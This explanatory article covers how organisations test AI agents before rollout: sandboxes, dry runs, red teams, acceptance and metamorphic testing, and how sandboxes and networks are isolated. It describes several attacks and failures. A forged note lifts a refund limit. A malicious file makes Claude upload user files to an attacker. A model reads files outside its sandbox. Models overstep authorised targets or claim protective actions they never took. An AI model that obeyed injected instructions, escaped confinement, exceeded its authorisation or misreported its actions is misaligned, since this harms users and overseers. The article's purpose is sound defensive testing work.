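# Testing AI tools before rollout: sandboxes, dry runs and internal red teams

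## What is being tested before an AI tool is rolled out?

Pre-rollout testing shows an organisation how an AI tool behaves before the tool is allowed to act on real customers, records or computer systems. The organisation can run the tool in a closed environment, try it on real work without letting its actions take effect, or ask its own staff to attack it. Both the companies that adopt AI tools and the laboratories that train the underlying models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, do this testing, though their aims partly differ.

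Most AI tools are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text to produce text in reply to text. A model can only produce text until a developer connects it to other software, which treats certain pieces of its output as commands to, for example, search a database, send a message or make a payment. Engineers call each such command a tool call. The AI tool is the whole product, made up of the model, its written instructions, the connected software, the permissions and the people who check its work. An agent is an AI tool that takes a series of actions through software and receives the result of each before choosing the next.

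### A refund assistant and one of its runs

Suppose an online retailer wants an agent to answer refund requests. It rents a model from an AI lab, writes instructions for it, and connects it to the incoming mail, the order database, the refund policy and the payment system, which limits the agent's refunds to $100 per order. Larger or unusual requests go to a clerk, who also reviews a sample of the closed cases each evening.

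One morning a customer writes that a kettle has arrived cracked. The run might go like this:

| Step | What the assistant does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the email | Kettle from order 5127 has a cracked lid; the customer wants the money back |
| 2 | Looks up order 5127 | One kettle, $64, delivered six days ago, no earlier refund |
| 3 | Compares the sender's address with the one on the order | The addresses match |
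| 4 | Opens the refund policy | Full refund for damage reported within 30 days |
| 5 | Orders a refund of $64 | The payment system accepts and returns a reference number |
| 6 | Emails the customer a confirmation | The message leaves |

At the end, the order record shows one refund of $64. The run's trajectory consists of the steps, the results, that final state and any reasoning the model wrote down.

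Testers need the trajectory because the confirmation email proves very little. If the payment system had returned an error at step 5, the assistant might still have sent the same message. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, separates the record of a run from its outcome. A flight-booking agent can write that it has booked the flight, but the run succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database. *Protective Capacity Hallucination* (2026) describes a more extreme version of this fault, in which models claim to take protective actions, such as alerting staff, in deployments that give them no means of doing so. The paper recommends judging such claims against what the model can do in the deployment under test.

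The opposite fault is reaching a good outcome by a bad process. If the assistant had skipped step 3, the customer would have received the same $64 and the same email, and only the trajectory would show that the assistant had paid without checking who was asking. Anthropic sketches a test for a similar refund agent that checks both the end state (ticket resolved, refund processed) and the tool calls, which must include an identity check, a refund of no more than $100 and a confirmation.

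### The same model with different permissions

A stranger emails to ask for a refund on a $900 camera. The email includes a fake note from head office saying the refund limit does not apply today. Security specialists call this prompt injection. Suppose the model treats the note as genuine and tries to grant the refund.

If the retailer lets the assistant only draft replies and propose refunds, the assistant writes a foolish draft and a clerk deletes it. If the assistant can issue refunds itself with the $100 limit in force, the payment system rejects the command, and the stranger can get at most $100 from that order. If the retailer has removed the limit to save its clerks some work, the stranger gets $900. The model makes the same mistake in all three cases, so a test of the model alone would give it the same score.

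Jackson and Khan, of the Vector Institute in Canada, point out that an agent that drafts emails for human review and one that sends them by itself may get identical scores on a fixed set of test questions, although the risks differ fundamentally. The clerk who reviews the drafts matters as much as the software, because a clerk who approves two hundred an hour without reading them has in effect allowed the agent to send emails by itself.

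Written instructions also change the result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of a model released in September 2026, reports that, in tests, the model handled harmful requests better on the company's own chat site, where it runs with added safety instructions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra attaches a similar condition to its most serious finding, which is that the model can discover and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems "with the right tools and access".

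Tests should therefore cover the configuration that will go live. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how control over AI systems might fail, warns that a safeguard may never have been tested with the permissions and components of the deployed system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says release criteria should be stricter or looser depending on an agent's autonomy, the sensitivity of its field and the range of things it can do. By that standard, the retailer's three configurations need three different tests, even though they use the same model.

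### The practices and where their names come from

The terms that follow describe different kinds of things. A sandbox is a place, a dry run is a way of running the tool, a red team is a group of people, and an acceptance test leads to a decision. An organisation can combine them, for instance by having its red team test the tool in a sandbox.

A sandbox is a computing environment that limits what a program inside it can read, change or contact. For the refund assistant, it would be a mock shop with invented customers and a payment system that moves no money, so that testers could see what the assistant does when its mistakes cannot reach anyone. Techopedia's *Sandboxing* traces the name to the children's sandbox. NIST's *Sandbox*, an entry in the US standards agency's glossary, includes a definition from March 2000 in which an untrusted application runs with only essential permissions, usually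 without access to files or the network. The stock example at the time was the Java applet, a small program that a web page ran on the visitor's own computer. According to TechTarget's *sandbox*, developers use sandboxes to try out new code, while security staff use them to open files that may be malicious. A sandbox for an agent has to do both jobs, since the product is unfinished and nobody can be sure that it will stay inside. Agents do sometimes get past a sandbox's limits. An outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in one to read files beyond it, an incident that Anthropic rated as low in severity.

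In a dry run, the tool does realistic work, but its actions are only recorded, simulated or held back. The retailer could feed the assistant last month's emails to see which refunds it would have granted and where it would have differed from the clerks. OpenAI did something similar with more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. In that simulation, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

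Shadow mode is a dry run on live inputs. The assistant receives this morning's mail at the same time as the clerks, and the retailer logs its answers without using them. This tests whether the assistant can handle what customers are writing now, including anything that last month's mail did not contain. *An Overview of Computer Software Acceptance Testing* (Wallace, 1986), a guide from the US National Bureau of Standards, describes an earlier form of the idea called "parallel testing", in which an organisation installs and tests a new system while people go on using the old one.

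An internal red team is a group of people inside the organisation who try to make its product fail or cause harm before outsiders do. At the retailer, they would write the fake note from head office themselves, along with many variations, to find out whether a dishonest customer could get money out of the assistant, and how much.

Computing took the idea of red teams from the military, where the red side in an exercise plays the enemy. Pentest Simplified's *red team*, a security glossary entry that relies on Wikipedia here, dates the term to the United States in the 1960s. The official security definition, in NIST's *red team* entry, stays close to the military one. It describes a group authorised to imitate an adversary's attack in order to improve the defence by showing what a successful attack does and what works against it. The defenders are called the blue team, and in NIST's *Red Team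 Blue Team Approach* they must defend over a significant period in realistic operating conditions. The University at Albany (2019) uses the term more broadly, for any simulation of an adversary's decisions or behaviour whose results are measured and used to improve the defences. AI laboratories use it more loosely still, since much of their red-teaming involves looking for harmful answers rather than breaking into a system.

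An acceptance test checks a system against criteria that the parties agreed beforehand and decides whether it is fit for use. The retailer might require that the assistant never pays without an identity check and that it agrees with an experienced clerk in 97 of 100 sample cases. The practice developed between customers and the firms that wrote software for them. Wallace says that developers test to find errors, while an acceptance test has to show that the system is acceptable to the customer. Contracts still shape the terminology. ISTQB's *Standard Glossary of Terms used in Software Testing* (2018), from the international body that certifies software testers, has a separate entry for tests of whether a system meets its contractual requirements. ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024) lists contractual acceptance testing alongside the user, operational and regulatory forms, and recommends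 that the intended users do the testing. With an AI tool, the hard part is often deciding what the correct answer would have been.

A staged rollout releases the tool to a small share of users or tasks and widens the release only if results stay acceptable. The retailer might start with one email in fifty, or with refunds under $20, and check whether the assistant does as well with real money as it did in rehearsal. Unlike the other practices, a staged rollout can harm customers. Wallace also describes phased installation, in which a new system replaces the old one part by part. OpenAI recently began the release of its GPT-5.6 models with a limited preview for a small group of partners, at the US government's request, and continued testing during the preview.

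### Measuring a model's limits and checking a product

"We tested it for safety" can refer to capability measurement or product validation, and people often take evidence for one as evidence for the other. In capability measurement, testers try to find the most that a model can do, so they remove the safeguards, supply good tools and try hard to get a strong performance. In product validation, they leave every safeguard on and try to find out how the finished tool behaves for the people who will use it.

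Anthropic's two Claude versions illustrate the difference because they share the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has extra safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and goes to vetted organisations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) keeps the same arrangement. For the 5.1 release, Anthropic tested Mythos to measure the underlying capability and Fable to see what ordinary users would get. It also keeps a "helpful-only" version from training, which has no safeguards and is not available to the public. When testers asked that version to run online influence campaigns, it scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the people being influenced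 were simulated and the test seemed too easy to distinguish between strong models.

Testing a model only with its safeguards on, or only with them off, is misleading. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that laboratories should publish both sets of results, for two reasons. First, a model may look safe only because it is weak, in which case its safeguards have not been shown to work and may fail with a stronger successor. Second, good results with the safeguards on do not show how much harm would follow if somebody bypassed them.

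Tests also differ in whether they measure what an agent can do or what it tends to do, which researchers call its propensity. When it launched GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. Because the 48% measures Sol's propensity without those safeguards, it does not show how often the product overstepped when customers used it. It also does not show the most Sol could have done if told to attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judges current methods unreliable for measuring both capabilities and propensities.

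The retailer will mostly do product validation. It cannot remove the safeguards that the laboratory trained into the model, but it can remove its own. Running the assistant in the mock shop without the $100 limit would show how large a refund a persuasive email can obtain, and so how much the retailer's safety depends on that one limit. This test is more valuable when the retailer knows less about who will be writing in. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that propensity depends on the conditions of deployment, so a deployer who is unsure of those conditions has to test capability instead. A shop with years of customer email can test the assistant on messages similar to those it will receive. Those records will be much less useful once customers start sending their own AI agents to argue for refunds.

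## How does this differ from acceptance testing of ordinary software?

Companies were acceptance testing new software long before anyone sold AI agents. Suppose the retailer had ordered a conventional refund program instead of the assistant. The customer would enter the order number, the date and the reason in a web form, and the program would apply fixed rules. Acceptance testing, as ISTQB defines it, would check that program against user needs and business processes as well as the requirements.

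### From requirement to sign-off

The retailer's staff first write down what they need: customers who report damage in time get their money back, strangers get nothing, and requests for large refunds go to a clerk. "In time" is too vague to test, so the next step is to turn each requirement into acceptance criteria. ISTQB's *Foundation Level Acceptance Testing* (2019), a syllabus for people who run such tests, requires each criterion to be a measurable statement that is either true or false. An example is "The program refunds the full price if the customer reports damage within 30 days of delivery." The syllabus recommends that business staff and testers write the criteria together, because testers who receive a vague requirement fill the gaps with their own assumptions and may run invalid tests.

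Testers then derive test cases from the criteria. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software and systems engineering — Software testing* (2022), the first part of the international 29119 series of testing standards, defines a test case as a set of preconditions, inputs and expected results. Many teams write each case as one sentence in a fixed pattern, such as "Given a $64 kettle delivered 30 days ago, when the customer reports damage from the address on the order, then the program refunds $64." In a second case, the kettle was delivered 31 days ago and the program should refuse the refund. Testers choose values on both sides of a limit because programmers often get limits wrong by one.

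The retailer and the testers also agree on what the tests must cover. The refund rules depend on three yes-or-no conditions: whether the address matches, whether the report is in time, and whether the amount is at most $100. These conditions have eight possible combinations, and a set of tests that includes all eight covers the rules completely.

Ideally, the clerks who will use the program run the tests. When a result differs from the expected one, the developers reproduce the failure, find the defect and fix it. The testers repeat the failed case to confirm the fix, then rerun the other cases to check whether it broke anything else (regression testing). Once all the criteria are met, the retailer signs off. The regression tests are repeated whenever something changes, which under the ISO/IEC/IEEE definition includes the program's environment as well as the program.

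### How tidy is ordinary software?

Acceptance testing assumes that testers know the right answer, that results repeat, that coverage shows how complete the tests are, that developers can find the cause of a failure, and that the product stays the same after sign-off. Writers on AI testing often describe ordinary software as more orderly than it is. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) write in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that traditional software is deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, a testing guide from the consultancy Thoughtworks, call determinism the single foundational assumption of traditional quality assurance.

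Ordinary software can also give irregular results and lack written requirements, so its contrast with AI tools is easy to overstate. The ISO/IEC/IEEE standard has an entry for non-deterministic systems, and it allows for cases where testers have only "an undocumented understanding of the required behaviour". Irregular results have long come from concurrency, where several processes run at once. If two clerks open the same order at the same moment and the programmers forgot to lock the record, both can pay the refund, and the fault may appear once a month. AI tools make several familiar problems much worse, and the useful question is how much worse each one gets.

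### Correct answers

A test oracle is whatever determines whether an output is correct. For the refund program, it is the expected result in each test case. The assistant has an oracle for part of its job, since a cracked kettle reported on day six calls for a $64 refund after an identity check. But the confirmation email can take many acceptable forms. And if a customer writes that the kettle worked for four days and then stopped heating, when the policy mentions only damage, one clerk would pay the refund and another would ask a supervisor.

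Huo and colleagues describe correctness for agents as "distributional rather than point-valued". Many answers are acceptable, and a test has to accept all of them while still catching the bad ones. Which answers are acceptable may also depend on who is asking. A person or a second model often has to judge the output, and these judges also make errors.

The oracle problem is serious in ordinary software too. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta, 2025) draws on a decade of automating tests at Meta, where the right outcome for one user can contradict the right outcome for another. It explains that researchers and companies have largely coped by treating the previous version of a program as the standard, so a test fails if a change alters the old behaviour. Because such tests have to pass on the current version, they cannot reveal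 bugs already in it.

The retailer could make the same mistake by requiring the assistant to agree with last month's clerks. If the clerks seldom compared addresses, an assistant that pays strangers would score higher than a careful one. Past decisions are a usable test oracle only after someone has checked a sample of them against the policy.

### Results that repeat

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same email can therefore lead to different replies. In an agent the differences accumulate, because each tool call determines what the model reads next. On one run the assistant opens the refund policy before the order, which is harmless, and on another it skips the identity check.

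Suppose an AI tool that handles refund requests skips a required check in one run out of 50. A tester who runs the case once will see a pass 98% of the time, and five runs in a row will all pass about 90% of the time. Yet a shop with 1,000 refund requests a day would make about 20 unchecked decisions daily. One run is too few to estimate the failure rate, and the number a tester needs depends on what rate the shop can tolerate.

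Huo and colleagues compare this with flaky tests, which pass on one run and fail on the next although nobody has changed the software. In conventional projects, engineers treat flakiness as a defect to remove, for instance by adding a missing lock. The test generator that Harman and colleagues describe keeps only tests that pass consistently. A tester who applied that policy to the refund assistant would discard the cases where its behaviour varies, including the skipped identity check.

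The standard definition of a non-deterministic system covers both outputs and final state, and testers can treat the two differently. They can let the wording of the assistant's emails vary freely, but the order record should end in the same state whenever the policy gives a clear answer.

### Knowing when to stop

For conventional code, tools can measure coverage, the share of statements or branches that the tests have executed. Engineers can also plant small faults in the program and count how many the tests detect, which gives a mutation score. None of these measures proves a program correct. The first testing principle in ISTQB's *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024) is that testing can show defects but cannot prove that there are none. Coverage does at least show which parts of the program have not been tested.

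Measuring how much of the code the tests run reveals little about an AI customer service assistant. The code that carries emails to the model and commands to the payment system may be only a few hundred lines long, and a single email could execute nearly all of them. What varies is how the model interprets the customer's message, which tools it calls and in what order.

Huo and colleagues conclude that there is no widely accepted standard for judging how thoroughly a set of tests has exercised an agent. Teams pick edge cases from experience, sample trajectories, group similar requests, or choose a failure rate they consider acceptable, and each choice is a judgement for one project. The retailer therefore learns little from a supplier's claim that its agent passed 10,000 tests, since all 10,000 might be requests about cracked kettles. The article proposes measuring coverage over patterns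 of tool use, trajectories, memory and side effects, but leaves how to measure it as an open problem.

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, takes a statistical approach to test adequacy, with obstacle detection for automatic trains as the main application. Wiesbrock argues that test cases must appear in the same proportions as in real use, and gives the example of a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94% on 900 cats and 100 dogs, 86% on 100 cats and 900 dogs, and 90.7% when cats and dogs appear in the proportions found in Germany. The retailer could likewise shift the assistant's score by changing the share of simple damage claims in the test mail.

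Representative sampling is the right way to estimate everyday performance but a poor way to test how the tool handles the fake note from head office in the $900 camera request. Last month's mail may contain no such note, but fraudsters will send hundreds once they learn that the trick works. The retailer needs one set of cases that mirrors its mail and another that its staff choose for the damage those cases could do. It should report the two results separately, because an average would not describe the tool's performance on either set.

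### Finding the cause of a failure

If the refund program pays a claim on day 31, a developer repeats the case, finds the line that has 31 where it should have 30, and corrects it. Each step is harder with the assistant. The failure may not recur when the developer repeats the case. No line in the model contains the 30-day rule, because the model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers whose individual meanings nobody knows. The retailer usually rewords the instructions, which may change the assistant's behaviour in cases unrelated to dates.

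Wiesbrock concludes that an AI system will always have some faults and that a single wrong answer does not show it to be defective. That is reasonable for a misread photograph of a cat, but less so for an agent with access to money. One $900 payment to a stranger might justify stopping the rollout until somebody understands what happened.

Errors are also harder to trace in long runs. Huo and colleagues point out that a wrong decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50, after many later decisions have built on it. In a benchmark they review, models searched for the faulty step by reading the whole run at once, going through it step by step, or repeatedly halving it. Even the strongest models located the step poorly. A more promising method has a model write down constraints that any correct run should satisfy, then checks every step against them and passes the list of violations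 to a judge. For the refund assistant, one such constraint would be "identity check before payment", and the first violation would show where to look.

Some failures are ordinary software bugs. If the order database returns a price in the wrong currency, conventional debugging will find the cause. Badagi and colleagues put tests of such conventional parts at the base of their five-layer testing scheme. The retailer can also move a rule out of the model and into ordinary code. If the payment system rejects every refund that lacks a recorded identity check, testers can verify that rule with conventional tests.

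### Changes after the signature

Conventional programs also depend on things that change, such as operating systems and other companies' online services. But a new version of the rented model behind the retailer's agent can alter any part of the agent's behaviour at once. Badagi and colleagues warn that a provider's update can silently change results across every prompt in an application, and that providers retire old models on their own schedule. A new version could be more capable on average and still be more easily persuaded by a sad story. If the retailer signed in March and the provider changed the model in June, the March results no longer describe the product customers use.

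The retailer can ask its supplier for a fixed version of the model and for notice before the supplier withdraws it. It can also run its regression tests on a schedule rather than waiting for the supplier to announce a change. Badagi and colleagues recommend keeping every version of the retailer's own instructions to the model and retesting after each edit.

Customers change as well. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025) defines concept drift as a change over time in the statistical properties of the input data that makes a model perform worse. A new product line could make the assistant perform worse in this way even if nobody has changed the assistant.

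The table sets out what the retailer knows after a successful acceptance test in each case.

| | Conventional refund program | Refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | It gave the agreed result in every test case | It kept the rules that testers could state; a person or model judged the rest |
| Repeatability | The same case will nearly always pass again | The case passed in a certain share of runs |
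| Coverage | The tests included every agreed combination of rules | The tests sampled some situations, and no accepted measure shows how much is left |
| Known failures | Developers found the defects and fixed them | Reworded instructions or outside limits made the failures rarer or blocked them |
| How long the result holds | Until the program or its surroundings change | For one model version, one set of instructions and a similar mix of customers |

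### Techniques that carry over

Testers of conventional software have several techniques that do not need an exact expected output. The simplest is to check the end state. Huo and colleagues cite two benchmarks, τ-bench and OSWorld, that assess both an agent's final answer and the state in which it leaves its environment. A thorough tester also looks for changes that nobody asked for. After the kettle run, every order except 5127 should be unchanged.

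In property-based testing, testers state a rule that must hold for every input and let a program generate many inputs. For the assistant, the rules might be that refunds on an order never exceed the price paid, that no payment comes before an identity check, and that the amount in the email equals the amount paid. Testers can apply these rules to emails for which nobody has worked out the right decision. But an assistant that refuses every claim breaks none of these rules, so the tests must also include plain, valid claims that it has to pay.

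Fault injection means making some part of the system fail on purpose. The most instructive fault for the retailer is a payment that succeeds although the reply never arrives. An assistant that treats the missing reply as a failed payment will pay again. Huo and colleagues report that agent frameworks, the toolkits developers use to build agents, rarely let testers inject such faults, and that only 7–8% of tests in open-source agent projects concern matters such as security, speed and recovery from errors. A retailer with a mock payment system can simulate a lost reply with a few lines of code.

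Regression suites carry over too, except that testers now compare pass rates. If 96% of runs passed before a model update and 91% pass after it, someone has to decide whether the drop is real or due to chance. ISTQB also warns that tests find fewer new defects the more often a team repeats them. Teams that keep rewording an agent's instructions until the suite passes speed this up by fitting the instructions to those particular cases. Keeping some cases back for the final check limits this problem.

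### A metamorphic test, worked through

In metamorphic testing, testers compare two outputs instead of judging whether a single output is right. They take an existing case, change its input in a known way, and check whether the output changes as it should. The ISO/IEC/IEEE term for the expected connection is "metamorphic relation". Harman and colleagues report that Meta has used the method to test its simulations of user behaviour.

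Metamorphic testing is most useful when there is no oracle, meaning no agreed correct answer to check against. The retailer's clerks disagree about the email reporting a kettle that stopped heating after four days, but the tester does not have to settle the matter. The assistant's decision should depend on the order, the fault and the date, not on the customer's spelling. The first relation is therefore that the same email with spelling mistakes must lead to the same decision and the same amount.

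The tester writes three variants of the email or its order record. The first has a dozen misspelled words. The second adds an opening sentence about the customer's holiday. The third changes only the kettle's price in the order record, from $64 to $48, so any refund must now be $48. The third is needed because an assistant that ignored the order record could pass the first two.

A single run of each version would mislead, since the assistant does not always treat even the original email in the same way. The tester therefore runs every version 20 times and resets the mock shop after each run. Without the reset, the second run would find a refund already on the order and rightly refuse. Suppose the results are these:

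| Version | Refund | Passed to a clerk | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original email | 17 (all $64) | 3 | 0 |
| Spelling mistakes | 8 (all $64) | 10 | 2 |
| Sentence about a holiday | 16 (all $64) | 4 | 0 |
| Price changed to $48 | 18 (all $48) | 2 | 0 |

The assistant grants a refund in 17 of 20 runs of the original email, which serves as the baseline. At that rate, two runs of the same email would disagree about a quarter of the time, so a tester who ran each version only once would raise many false alarms. The holiday sentence makes no notable difference, and the change of price has the required effect. But spelling mistakes cut the number of refunds from 17 to 8, and chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than once in 100 such comparisons.

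The tester has found a fault without knowing whether the customer deserved the refund. Customers who write badly, including people writing in a second language, get worse treatment for the same broken kettle. The next step is to read the trajectories of the 12 runs that gave no refund and see what the assistant wrote about those emails.

Metamorphic testing has two limits. An assistant that makes the same mistake every time, such as refunding every kettle, passes. The tester also has to be right about which details are irrelevant, and might wrongly include the sender's email address, which the identity check depends on. Wiesbrock objects that metamorphic testing produces more test cases without dealing with the statistical nature of AI systems. Repeating the runs addresses part of this objection, but it doesn't show how many real customers misspell their complaints, which the retailer needs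 to know to judge how serious the fault is.

### Checklists and standards for AI systems

Huo and colleagues give organisations a checklist to complete before deployment. An organisation should be able to record trajectories, know the likely failures in its field, have acceptance criteria, have run the whole workflow in a close copy of the live system, and have decided which actions need human approval and how to undo mistakes. Recording comes first because it works with any model, including one whose inner workings the organisation cannot see.

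The article advises writing acceptance criteria about trajectories or about results over many runs. The retailer's requirement that the assistant agree with an experienced clerk in 97 of 100 sample cases fits that advice and can still be judged true or false, as ISTQB's syllabus requires. The requirement that the assistant never pays without an identity check is harder to test, because no number of successful runs can establish "never". The retailer must either enforce that rule in the payment system or set an acceptable failure rate.

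Under the checklist, organisations should also report how adequate their testing was, using figures such as the diversity of trajectories and the share of known failure types covered. There is no accepted measure of adequacy, so readers have nothing to compare these figures with. The article reviews other people's experiments and makes an argument, but includes no trial of the checklist. Its title overstates what testing can do, because tests cannot prove the absence of defects and so cannot make a deployment free of risk.

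Formal standards for testing AI systems are recent. ISO/IEC published its overview of AI testing in November 2025, and *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026), from the certification company SGS, calls it the first milestone in a new series. The overview keeps the processes, paperwork and test design techniques of the 29119 series and explains how to apply them to AI. Under its approach, a system's risks determine which tests it needs. It also adds specialist tests for data quality and AI models, and specialist measures of coverage. Nine months after the overview was published, Huo and colleagues still found no widely accepted standard for judging whether testing is adequate.

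Parts of the document suit laboratories better than adopters. A retailer that rents its model cannot test the quality of training data it never sees, but it can check its own order records and refund policy for errors. Other parts of the series cover verification and validation, red-teaming, and generative AI that answers a text prompt with text. The text-to-text part fits the assistant's emails but not the payments it makes, so the retailer will have to write its own criteria for those.

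## How is a safe test environment built?

A mock shop for the refund assistant needs invented customers and a fake payment service. The retailer also has to decide which tools the assistant gets, what separates it from the host machine, which network addresses it can reach, which credentials and data it can find, how to reset everything to its starting state, and where the logs go. Even a strong virtual machine gives little protection if somebody has left the password to the live payment system inside it.

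### Where the model sits

A rented model runs on its developer's servers, outside the sandbox. The sandbox needs to confine the work that other software does on the model's instructions. Inspect, a free program for testing AI models from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, keeps the two separate. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes the sandboxing add-ons that the institute released in August 2025.

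Suppose a tester asks a coding agent to add up last month's refunds from a file. Inspect creates a sandbox, copies the file into it and sends the task to the model. The model replies with a command. Inspect runs it in the sandbox and returns the output to the model, which sends the next command. When the model stops, Inspect scores the result and deletes the sandbox.

The agent's commands run in a sandbox that holds neither the key used to bill the tester for the model nor the main record of the run. The controller, which is the program that talks to the model, runs outside the sandbox and survives if the sandbox breaks. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the first version of Claude Cowork, the company's desktop agent for office work, which ran entirely inside a virtual machine. Any failure while that machine started made the product unusable, so Anthropic moved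 the controller outside and left only code execution inside.

The controller still has to read whatever comes back from the sandbox, and AISI expects that agents may one day use that channel to attack Inspect's own code. A more ordinary danger is misunderstanding what the sandbox covers. According to Inspect's documentation, only the work that a tool explicitly hands over runs in the sandbox, while the tool's own code runs outside it. If the retailer's developer writes a refund tool that calls the payment company directly, the call leaves from the controller, where the sandbox's limits don't apply, and a customer receives real money during the test.

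### Tools and the machine underneath

AISI sorts isolation along three axes: the tools the model has, the separation from the host machine, and access to the network.

Restricting the tools takes the least effort. The refund assistant needs five, for reading mail, looking up orders, opening the policy, ordering refunds and sending replies. It has no tool for running programs, so it has few ways to attack the machine it runs on. But a coding agent needs a command line, through which it can run almost anything, and forbidding particular commands works badly. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, cites a team that tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from public software projects and found gaps in 69% to 98.6% of them, depending on the kind of bypass.

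Restrictions must also be enforced where the agent cannot change them. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four popular open-source agents and found that all of them enforced file restrictions at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming messages. An attacker who takes over that code may therefore be able to switch off the restrictions too. Operating systems avoid this by enforcing restrictions in the kernel, the core program that every other program must go through to open a file or a connection. Methods of separating a sandbox from its host differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel the agent can access.

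| Boundary | How it works | What the agent still shares with the host |
|---|---|---|
| Process limits | The operating system refuses a program certain files, connections or requests | The kernel and any files the rules allow |
| Container | The program gets its own view of files and processes | The kernel |
| Container with a substitute kernel, such as gVisor | An extra program answers the agent's requests in the kernel's place | The kernel, but only through that extra program |
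| Virtual machine | Software called a hypervisor gives the sandbox a kernel of its own | The hypervisor and the physical machine |
| Separate hardware | The test runs on a computer that does nothing else | Only the network, if anyone connects it |

Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a product that gives each coding agent a small virtual machine, or microVM. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) compared three microVM products with gVisor and a plain container. They ran all five on one machine with default settings and checked 14 kernel features that past attacks had relied on. A program could reach 5 of these features inside gVisor, 11 in the plain container, and 7, 11 and 12 in the three microVM products. These counts don't measure whether a program could exploit the features it reached, and they leave out the extra barrier of a microVM's own kernel. Still, the microVM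 results varied enough that a buyer should ask about a product's settings as well as its type.

In the same comparison, some products adopted security fixes at once, while one was more than 471 days behind. Another product's isolation software had no published flaws, but it also had no continuous automated testing and no academic study. Andronchik and Lokhmakov therefore classify its record as unmeasured rather than safe.

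### Matching the isolation to the risk

With AISI's toolkit, testers can start by isolating tests in Docker containers on one machine, use Kubernetes to manage many containers in more complex set-ups, and use full virtual machines for high-risk tests. AISI leaves the choice to the senior person responsible for the test and the technical lead, who discuss it case by case.

*Isolation Levels*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, describes two settings based on the same judgement. Under "standard", the agent's commands usually run in an ordinary container, and the author of the test task decides what the network allows. Under "strict", the container runs without special privileges behind a stronger boundary, and only the person launching the tests can open the network. METR advises using strict for every test that can run that way.

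The strict setting also has a rule that any organisation could copy. If a task needs something the strict setting forbids, the system refuses to start the test and names the setting that caused the conflict. If the system dropped the control and ran the test anyway, the tester would wrongly believe the control was still in place.

The refund assistant cannot run programs, so most of its risk comes from the payment and mail tools, and the retailer should focus on those. If the retailer later gives the assistant a tool for running code, perhaps to analyse spreadsheets from business customers, an ordinary container will no longer be enough.

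### Network, credentials and data

A test that doesn't need network access should run without it. Inspect's automatic configuration blocks the sandbox's network access, but a custom configuration replaces the automatic one entirely. Because Docker allows outgoing internet traffic by default, the sandbox can then reach the internet unless the custom configuration blocks it. Some model providers also run web search on their own servers, where the sandbox's rules have no effect, so METR treats turning on web search as granting network access.

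When a test needs the network, the usual method is to allow only a list of permitted addresses. Claude Cowork's list included Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions and an attacker's key to that service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's account, at a permitted address. Anthropic concluded that permitting a domain gives access to every function available there. The flaw was in a relay that Anthropic had written, while the well-tested hypervisor and gVisor did not fail.

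At METR's strict level of network isolation, requests usually pass through a relay outside the sandbox that lets the agent read from named sites but not post to them. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* gives the example of an agent that can download public code but cannot upload changes. METR acknowledges that an agent could still send data out by putting it in the address of a page it requests.

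The best way to protect credentials is to keep them out of the sandbox. The University of Cambridge describes a trial set-up for its developers in which the only host files a sandboxed coding agent can access are those of the project it is working on. The user's Claude login token also stays on the host. If the agent needs an outside service, a relay can add the real key after the request has left the sandbox, so the agent never holds it.

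Testers should copy data into the sandbox. Inspect normally blocks Docker sandboxes from writing to folders on the host, because an agent with that access could rewrite the configuration file that sets the next test's privileges.

### Resetting the state and protecting the logs

Inspect gives every test case a fresh sandbox and deletes it afterwards, so that no refund is left over from an earlier run. Testers using virtual machines can instead save a snapshot and return to it. *Secure Agent Harness Execution*, from the security company CrowdStrike, adds an inspection before the reset, since resetting also erases the traces of anything odd the agent did. Rashidi's survey includes a system that saves only the differences between states and can return to an earlier state in a few milliseconds.

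A reset restores only what is in the snapshot. If the retailer's fake payment service runs on another machine that the snapshot doesn't cover, it keeps its record of the $64 refund after the reset removes the refund from the order database. The assistant then starts the next run with payment and order records that don't match.

The agent cannot reach the controller's log, but the log contains only commands and their text output. A single command can start a script that takes many actions, so testers also need records from the services around the agent, such as the relay's connections, the payment service's orders and the mail server's messages. Each service should send its records to a machine that the agent cannot contact, using an account that can add entries but not change them. The grader needs similar protection. METR recommends putting hidden tests and reference answers in a container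 with no network connection so that the agent cannot look them up.

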